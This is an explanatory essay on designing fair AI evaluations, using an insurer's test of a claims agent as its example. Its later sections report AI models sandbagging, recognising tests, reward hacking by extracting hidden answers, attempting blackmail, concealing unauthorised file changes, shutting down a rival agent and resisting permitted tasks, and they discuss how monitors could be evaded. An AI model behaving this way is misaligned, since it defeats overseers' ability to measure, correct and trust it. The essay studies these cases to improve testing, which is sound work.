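Blind grading keeps graders from favouring one side unless they can work out who made each decision, as some probably could in GDPval. The insurer can check this by asking its graders to guess. With 200 decisions, half of them the agent's, they would get about 100 right by chance and rarely more than 114, so a higher score means the blinding has failed.

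Participants' and graders' pay should not depend on the result. A flat hourly rate achieves that but removes a reason to work carefully, so the insurer should mix in some claims with known answers to check whether graders are being careful. The rate also has to be high enough to attract people who dislike the conditions. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher rates.

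Finally, the insurer should bar managers from using the test data in staff appraisals. A shadow run reveals the handlers' errors as well as the agent's. In the earlier example, the experts would find 46 claims that handlers got wrong, and each file shows who settled the claim. Handlers who expect their manager to see those errors have a strong reason to avoid difficult claims during the test. The insurer can replace names with codes and give the key to someone outside the claims department, with a written exception for suspected fraud.

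In a small team, a manager may still recognise who handled a memorable claim. The insurer also can't honestly promise that the overall result won't affect jobs, because the test is partly meant to inform decisions about them. It can guarantee everyone who takes part a job for a fixed period, such as two years. That would reduce the fear without removing it, and the insurer would have to include the guarantee in the cost of the test.

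## When developers and evaluators gain from the result

The vendor stands to gain or lose more money from the claims test than any handler does, and it often controls more of the set-up. It can raise its agent's score without falsifying anything, because several routine choices affect the result.

The vendor can choose which version of its agent to submit. It might enter one that reads every file five times, then supply a cheaper one that reads each file once. It can also choose which results to publish. If six insurers have tested the agent, the vendor may include only the two best results in its sales brochure.

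The vendor may also decide when testing stops. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 5%. The vendor looks at the first 100 claims, stops if fewer than 4% are wrong, and otherwise continues to 400. This rule gives it a 32% chance of reporting an error rate below the handlers' 4%, compared with 15% if it had to score all 400.

Grading can also change the score. If the agent makes 20 errors on 400 claims and the vendor's staff persuade the graders not to count five of them because they are debatable, the error rate falls from 5% to 3.75%. A testing company that hopes the vendor will hire it again has a motive to accept the vendor's arguments.

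### The best of 27 versions

Repeated scoring on one hidden set can make a lucky version look good, and scoring each version on fresh claims doesn't prevent this. Suppose the vendor has 27 versions of the agent, all with a true error rate of 5%, and scores each on its own sample of 400 claims. Any one version has a 3.55% chance of making 12 errors or fewer, but the chance that at least one of the 27 will is 1 − (1 − 0.0355)²⁷, or about 62%.

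| Versions scored | Average error rate of the best one | Chance that at least one scores below 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 15% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 39% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 80% |
| 27 | 3.0% | 99% |

The vendor can then truthfully report that its agent got only 3% of real claims wrong. The insurer would expect the agent to save £18,000 a month compared with its handlers, but would lose that much instead.

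Trying many versions is a normal way to develop software, and if the versions really differ in accuracy, the winner will probably be better than average. But the score used to pick the winner still overstates its accuracy. The insurer can correct for this by testing the winner once more on 400 new claims, where it would make 20 errors on average.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. Developers advertise high leaderboard rankings, so they can gain a lot from a few extra points.

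*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found no private versions from university labs, and concluded that only some developers knew they could test this way.

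To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the effect of private testing, but its figures are inconsistent. In one place, testing ten versions adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50.

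LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that can keep the higher of two noisy scores still gains points from noise alone, and it gains more when it can choose from 27. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a model rated 17 points above another is expected to win about 52.4% of the votes between them. That lead is small, but it was enough to pass four models.

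LMArena also replied that any developer could submit any number of versions, within the site's capacity, and that large companies submit more because they build more. According to The Decoder, its operators told critics that private testing helps developers find the version people prefer. This is a fair defence of private testing, but it doesn't justify publishing the score used to choose that version.

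The critics also had an interest in the result, because several of them worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had entered its own models. They disclosed this. They began the study after noticing that voters saw their model less often than rival models.

Private testing also lets developers collect voters' prompts and train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their training mix from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A vendor that scores 27 versions on real claims could likewise train on up to 10,800 of those claims.

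Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. Going by the table above, a limit of three would remove about half of the false improvement. Publishing every score would show readers how many attempts the best one came from.

The organisers have since changed some of their rules. LMArena (2025) began recording changes to its methods in a public log that September. The organisation, now called Arena, requires developers to confirm in writing that an unreleased model is identical to the one they will release, under rules dated 30 April 2026 (Arena, 2026). If the public version differs, or isn't released within two weeks of the score, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test that version.

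These rules make it harder for a developer to get a high score with one version and release a different one. They don't correct the best-of-27 effect, because a developer can release the version whose score was raised by luck. Votes cast after the release will gradually reduce the effect of luck on the score, but by then the developer has had its launch-day publicity.

### Developers rating their own research

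AI companies also grade themselves when they report how much of their research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in its R&D Automation Index that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The index measures how much of the work Claude carries out largely by itself, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

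Such a share depends heavily on the unit of work. Suppose the claims agent settles 520 of the insurer's 2,000 monthly claims, or 26%. If all 520 are simple claims that take a handler 20 minutes each, and complicated ones take two hours, the agent does only about 12% of the work measured in hours. The share also doesn't measure whether the work was good or whether the company got more done.

It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would gain more from a high number or a low one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported in November that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a high figure. But a high figure can also suggest that the company has passed a danger threshold in its own safety policy. Critics use the figure too, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints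 about the company that includes the 26%.

OpenAI's claim is about a type of task rather than a share of the work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both wrote the definition and made the measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

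METR conducted the most thorough outside check, which covers only Anthropic. It spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive.

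The two figures, 12 and 1.9, can both be roughly right. If AI made half of the research 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the research as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/12)). But the METR programmers misjudged their own speed by nearly 40 percentage points, which is a reason to trust the 12 less than the 1.9.

METR's estimate can't verify the 26% because it measures the pace of progress, not who does the work. It also uses Anthropic's version of a benchmark index and data Anthropic supplied. The estimate is still relevant to the safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

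Outsiders could check the index directly by drawing a random sample of the rated tasks, hiding Claude's ratings and having two people rate each task from the logs. If the human raters put Claude in the lead on 15% of the sampled tasks, compared with 26% in Claude's own ratings, readers would know how much the figure depends on who does the rating.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes the best experiment on how evaluators are chosen and paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many industrial plants to commission an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the customer.

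The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years. Under this system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings, which the researchers call back-checks
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

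The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

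Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how well central payment would work without back-checks, or how well random assignment would work without either.

### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

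The insurer could copy most of the Gujarat system. It owns the claims, so the tester doesn't need the vendor's permission to see them. It could pick one testing company at random from an approved list and pay it a fixed fee from a budget that neither the vendor nor the claims department controls. A second company could then regrade a random tenth of the results.

Suppose the tester has wrongly excused eight errors out of 400 decisions, which lowers the agent's measured error rate by two percentage points. Regrading 40 of the decisions has a 57% chance of including at least one of the eight, and regrading 80 raises that to 83%. A single disagreement proves little, since honest graders also disagree. But ten disagreements that all favour the vendor are unlikely to be chance, because unbiased graders would produce that pattern only about once in 1,000 times.

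The developers of the most advanced models are in a stronger position than the plants were. Gujarat's law required the plants to be audited, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers and can decide how much to show them. An evaluator may need the developer's unreleased models, internal records and hours of staff time, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer even if a central fund pays its bills.

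Refusing fees removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on developers. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News, but AI companies give it access to models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research. A developer could stop providing either. This doesn't show that METR softens its findings, and it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold.

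Random assignment is also harder with so few evaluators. Business Standard reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. Evaluators also specialise. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and a group that studies deception by AI systems can't easily do each other's reviews. If only two organisations can do a particular review and one has a conflict of interest, only the other is eligible, so the assignment can't be random.

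Back-checks are easier to carry over. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of tests or reread a sample of logs without repeating the whole review. That evaluator would need the same model version and access, so the developer would have to agree in advance. A fund that all developers pay into would help with fees and could buy computing time, so that evaluators don't have to accept it as a gift. Forcing a reluctant developer to open its records would probably take a law.

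### The terms of recent outside reviews

The agreements behind recent reviews vary widely. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI, with one person from each. The two had deep access and wrote a 61-page report for the company. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and agreed to publish only a broad summary.

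METR's October 2026 review for Anthropic was much lighter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. They had begun the work before Anthropic announced that it would give METR employee-level access, which NDTV describes in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside assessors, including the one described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

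| Review | Access and time | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Two people for three weeks; code, monitoring settings, documents and about a dozen staff interviews | OpenAI could redact the public summary, and the reviewers could not disclose its redactions |
| METR's misalignment review for Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review; it made no redactions |
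| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, published November 2026 | About 11 weeks; internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |
| METR inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
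| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed areas | Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

A veto affects what readers can conclude even if the developer never uses it. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews and blocks the three damning ones. The public sees seven favourable reviews and no sign of the others. Anthropic didn't block the October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that METR changed only minor wording and points of method after the company's comments. But readers can't tell from one published review how often a developer has blocked others.

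Redactions do less harm when the reviewer can describe them. METR studied AI research at Anthropic, and the company redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to a METR statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what sped up the research would reveal trade secrets and help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

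That is a serious reason, since a list of what works would be useful to any competitor. But the company also decides what counts as a secret. A second evaluator could reduce this problem by reading the full report and stating publicly whether the redacted parts support the conclusions, without publishing those parts. METR itself had a similar role in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied both the redacted and the unredacted drafts.

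Time limits can also affect a result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with so little time can't fix a faulty test and rerun it, so it may miss a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish evaluators who can only send prompts and read the answers from those who can inspect and retrain the model. A finding of no problem is weaker evidence when the evaluator could only prompt the model.

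Developers do have security reasons for restricting access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists risks such as stolen models and leaked passwords, and divides the precautions between developer and evaluator. Google supported the work, so even research on how much access developers should give is partly funded by a developer.

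UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison holds for the office space and daily access, but a bank can't choose its regulator or negotiate what the inspector may publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must also be independent of the developer, for instance by owning none of its shares. That condition addresses financial interests, but the company still chooses its evaluator.

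OpenAI's four agreements do not go as far. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes them but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Apollo's access is limited to certain areas, which is consistent with that view, though four months is much longer than most outside evaluators have had.

### Separating the roles

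The insurer can write better terms than these because it is the customer and can refuse to buy an agent that the vendor won't submit to a proper test. The tester should send its full report to the insurer, and the vendor can add a written reply but not edit the report. The contract should also state who owns the results, which Epoch AI and OpenAI failed to make clear to the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath.

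A small insurer without enough people for four separate groups can let the tester organise the grading, as long as the graders don't know whose decision they are reading. The vendor should have no role other than builder.

| Role | Before the test | During and after the test | Conflict to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder: the vendor | Submits one frozen version and lists every earlier version it has scored on the insurer's claims | Answers technical questions; replies to the report in writing | Choosing the claims, seeing the answers or deciding when to stop |
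| Tester: an outside company | Writes down the sample size, stopping rule and method of analysis | Runs the agent, logs every run and reports all the results | Fees or future work that depend on the vendor or the score |
| Grader: claims experts from outside the department | Agree what counts as a serious error | Judge decisions without names; a second group regrades a random sample | A job or bonus that depends on the agent's success or failure |
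| Decision-maker: a named executive | Sets the pass mark and approves the budget for the test | Reads the full report and records the reasons for the decision | A bonus tied to the project, or power to change the pass mark after seeing the score |

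## When the tested system responds to the stakes

Separating the roles makes it harder for people to distort the result, but the claims agent can still behave differently because of the test. It reads whatever the insurer gives it, which could include a memo about what will happen if it does well. It may then *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform. It may show *evaluation awareness*, which means recognising that it is being tested, and take more care than it would at work. It may also get a high score in a way the insurer didn't intend, which is known as *reward hacking*.

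A language model could do any of these things without having anything like a person's fear or ambition. Testers should therefore keep their record of what the agent did separate from their theory of why.

### Scoring low on purpose

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions by AI models, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately failing a test. In some scenarios, a model had to answer questions after reading that a high score would trigger the removal of one of its capabilities. Models sometimes scored low on purpose. The evidence that this was deliberate comes from the reasoning they wrote before answering.

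Across 26 types of test, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time. This rate includes every kind of covert action, not just sandbagging. Training o3 to reason about written rules against such behaviour reduced the rate to 0.4%. The study is good evidence that models can sandbag, but its scenarios were artificial and o3 is now old, so it is a poor guide to how often a current claims agent would.

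Suppose the insurer's project memo says that 30 handlers will lose their jobs if the agent's error rate is below 4%, and someone leaves the memo in the agent's document folder. The idea that an agent would get claims wrong to protect the handlers is pure speculation, but the insurer can measure whether the memo affects its error rate by running the agent twice on the same 400 claims, once with the memo and once without. If the agent gets 14 claims wrong both times, 30 wrong only with the memo and 6 wrong only without it, its error rate is 11% with the memo and 5% without. The 95% margin of error on that six-point difference is about 2.9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

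The insurer would then know that the memo lowered the score, but not whether the agent meant to fail. The agent might have read the memo as an instruction to be cautious, or any extra document might have distracted it. A third run with an equally long memo about the office car park would test the second possibility.

Many low scores have nothing to do with stakes or sabotage. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,730 runs of agents built on nine models. In one test, agents were told not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. This lowered its score, even though it was arguably following instructions. Setting a model to reason for longer also reduced accuracy in most runs.

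### Recognising a test

OpenAI and Apollo Research also measured evaluation awareness, which rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Such measurements rely on what a model writes in its reasoning, so they miss tests that the model recognises but doesn't mention. They can also count cases where the model mentions a test but behaves as usual. One experimental run doesn't establish a rate for released products, but it shows that awareness can change a lot during training.

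This can make a new version of an agent look better than it is. If the agent recognises a fraction *a* of the test cases, the measured rate of some fault is:

r = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Here r₁ is the fault rate when the agent recognises the test and r₀ the rate when it doesn't. Suppose the claims agent skips the policy's exclusions page on 5% of claims, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test 2% of the time, the test would show a fault rate of 4.9%. At 20.6% the test would show 4%, and at 80% only 1%. The insurer could easily mistake the lower fault rate for better work, although the agent would still skip the page on 5% of ordinary claims.

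The OpenAI–Apollo study found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being tested than when they are not. The study therefore couldn't rule out that some of the drop in o3's covert action rate, from 13% to 0.4%, came from the model recognising the tests.

Results from a well-known test are especially hard to interpret. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of one invented scenario. Anthropic later changed its training, and several newer models never attempted blackmail in the original test, but the company acknowledged that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced this result. A new scenario with the same conflict would be better evidence of improvement than another blackmail-free result on the original test.

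The problem persists in newer models. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and observed substantial awareness of being evaluated, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, but didn't publish a rate. Anthropic has also warned potential shareholders that models may notice an evaluation and change their behaviour, according to *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* (Tom's Hardware).

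### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking made it almost impossible for METR to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

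METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

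| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

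The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the testers discard the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so relabelling a few long tasks can change it substantially. Discarding cheating attempts also removes data on long tasks, where the test has the least, and METR was left with no data at all for several informative long tasks.

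METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the developer supplied part of the evidence.

### Choosing the scoring rule

The insurer could face the same choice. Suppose it forgets to remove the payment record from some old claim files. Out of 400 claims, the agent decides 364 correctly by reading the policy, gets 20 wrong and reaches the right answer on 16 by copying the recorded payment. Its error rate is 9% if copying counts as failure, 5% if it counts as success and 5.2% if the insurer discards the 16 copied claims. The four-point difference between counting copying as failure and counting it as success is worth £72,000 a month.

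Counting the 16 claims as failures measures how often the agent did the job as the insurer intended, but the agent might have decided some of them correctly without the record. Counting them as successes credits the agent with something it can't do at work, because a new claim has no payment to copy. Discarding them assumes that they resemble the rest, but an agent may well take shortcuts mainly on claims it would otherwise get wrong.

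The vendor can make a reasonable argument for 5%, and a handler who fears for her job can make one for 9%, so the insurer has to choose the rule before anyone sees the results. Counting shortcuts as failures is a sensible default, as long as the insurer also reports how many there were and the results under the other rules. An agent that made 36 errors without taking shortcuts would also score 9%, but it would need better judgement, while the agent that copied payments mainly needs to be tested without payment records.

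The best remedy is to remove the records from every file and run the test again. If the agent then gets six of the 16 wrong and nothing else changes, its error rate is 6.5%, which is closer to what the insurer wanted to know. The test plan should allow for this kind of rerun in advance, or the vendor will have a reason to ask for one whenever it dislikes the score.

Testers also have to define what counts as cheating. METR believes that the exact wording of the task and the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats. Exame describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create and carry out example interactions with web pages. It found a page about an unsolved murder, filled in a form with an invented tip and sent it to the police. The message went to spam and never reached the investigation. Anthropic's instructions had banned several sensitive actions but not submitting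 forms, so a grader who applied only the written rules would have had trouble calling this a violation, even though it was plainly harmful.

### Behaviour and motive

A transcript, the full record of what an agent read, wrote and did, can show which route it took. The agent's motives are harder to establish because its stated reason for an action may not be the real one.

Mythos 5 claimed to be in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic later altered the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so its stated belief can't fully explain what it did. There is also little sign of a separate hidden aim, because the models kept trying to solve the exercise throughout.

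For the insurer, a different comparison helps with each kind of suspicious result:

| Result | Possible response to the test | Other explanations | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| More errors when a memo mentions a consequence | The agent fails on purpose | It reads the memo as an instruction, or extra text distracts it | The same claims with an unrelated memo |
| More checking in the test than at work | The agent recognises the test | Test files are tidier, or the claims differ | The same files in both settings |
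| Correct answers without the expected steps | The agent takes a shortcut | The instructions allowed it, or the log is incomplete | The same claims with the shortcut removed |

Invented scenarios can expose more extreme behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. Exame reports that in one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and concealed them in 11. In one run, it altered files so that an experiment appeared to work even though the intended intervention had not been applied.

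Concealment is stronger evidence of something wrong than a low score, because an honest mistake seldom involves concealment. But the researchers chose scenarios that were likely to produce failures, and they warn that 20 runs per model can't support a general safety ranking. Two models with the same true rate would still show a gap as large as 19 against 15 out of 20 by chance about 18% of the time. Even 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

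### Anthropic's high-stakes assessment

Companies have to combine evidence of this kind into an overall judgement about risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" that mainly covers Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2. The section assesses whether models used inside Anthropic or by its customers could cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions.

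The section's argument rests on several claims rather than a single test. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm without detection). It expects little harm from known misalignment, and thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, unknown misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. To limit damage from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it also relies on safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes.

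The assessment covers diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse work across many tasks instead of failing one conspicuously. An insurer would find this very hard to detect, because an agent that could achieve a 4% error rate but deliberately made errors 5% of the time would look exactly like one with a true error rate of 5%.

ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes some of the behaviour behind Anthropic's risk assessment. Mythos 5 gave misleading impressions of the quality of its work and tried to get around limits in test environments. When several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and ratings, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. It also sometimes resisted permitted tasks that it judged harmful. Anthropic designed these conditions to bring out extreme behaviour, so the results can't be used to estimate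 how often such behaviour occurs in normal use.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Those incidents were accidents in tests meant to measure hacking skill, and they helped change a rating of how models behave.

METR's reviewers have broadly agreed with Anthropic's ratings but doubted some of the methods. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment. The August report acknowledges, among its limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

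According to Mowshowitz, METR again questioned the methods in its October review of the August section but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's own report, so their agreement isn't a second measurement.

The rating was still "low" in November for the newer Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees but objects that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression whether a model has crossed a threshold. The insurer would have the same problem if it waited for the results before deciding how many shortcuts were too many.

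### Reducing the effect on the test

The simplest precaution is to give the agent only the information it needs to settle claims, leaving out the vendor's contract, the handlers' jobs and the score that would end the trial. The insurer can check this by reading the complete input for a few claims, including attachments and automatic messages. The agent may still guess at consequences that nobody mentions. Some consequences do belong in the test, however. If the agent will be told at work that a person reviews every payment over £5,000, it should be told this in the test too, since the information may make it more or less careful.

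Replaying recorded conversations gives the agent fewer cues that it is being tested, because the cases are real. Replacing personal details can bring some of those cues back, for example if every customer is called Jane Smith and lives at 1 Test Street, so the invented details should vary as much as real ones do. Real cases also can't cover everything. The insurer may have no closed claim in which a broker offers the agent a bribe, so it would have to invent one.

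The insurer can also compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its behaviour on ordinary claims. Suppose the agent opens the exclusions page on 98% of 400 test claims but on 90% of 2,000 claims in a shadow run. The 95% margin on the difference is about 1.9 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. To rule out a difference in the claims themselves, the insurer could run copies of 200 shadow claims through the test environment. It would be mildly reassuring if the agent opened the page equally often on the copies and the originals, but this would also happen if it recognised both settings as tests.

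Reading transcripts reveals problems that scores don't show. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help read the logs from four tests. They found agents that had looked up a test's answers online instead of solving the task, and agents that had paid with the wrong credit card in flight-booking tasks. One set of results was invalid because an agent's software contained leaked test data, which the researchers discovered only after paying for a large number of runs.

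An AI reader makes mistakes too. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic advises checking AI graders against human experts and publishing the statistical uncertainty. Suppose an AI reader flags 60 of the insurer's 2,000 transcripts and experts confirm problems in 30 of them. The experts also read 200 of the 1,940 unflagged transcripts and find two more problems. At that rate, the AI reader missed about 19, which brings the total to roughly 49. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two problems found in the sample.

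Transcripts are a weaker check for sandbagging, because the visible actions may look like ordinary mistakes. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of using a model to check 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. If a check of that size found nothing, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the checking model caught only half of the cases. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without mentioning it in its reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts this will remain true as models become more capable, and the 1,000 transcripts can't settle the question, because the check would miss a model that sandbagged without mentioning it.

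Training can make written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts without changing its behaviour. METR credits OpenAI with not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the exposure of reasoning to grading pressure among the problems it discusses in Anthropic's August report. The insurer should ask its vendor whether training penalised the model for its reasoning before relying on what the agent writes.

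METR also found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehavior. METR would expect more dangerous tendencies to come to light in the same way. But METR could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, although it means that the rate of misbehavior isn't reassuring by itself, whether it is high or low.

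The insurer can make a falling rate easier to interpret by testing its reviewers. It could mix 50 transcripts with known faults into the normal pile and count how many the reviewers find. If they keep finding about 45, a drop in detected shortcuts from 4% to 1% probably isn't due to careless reading. But the planted faults can only resemble misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of. METR considers it impossible to establish through ordinary pre-release testing that a model hasn't become better at evading monitoring. Establishing this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an insurer buying a claims agent is unlikely to get.
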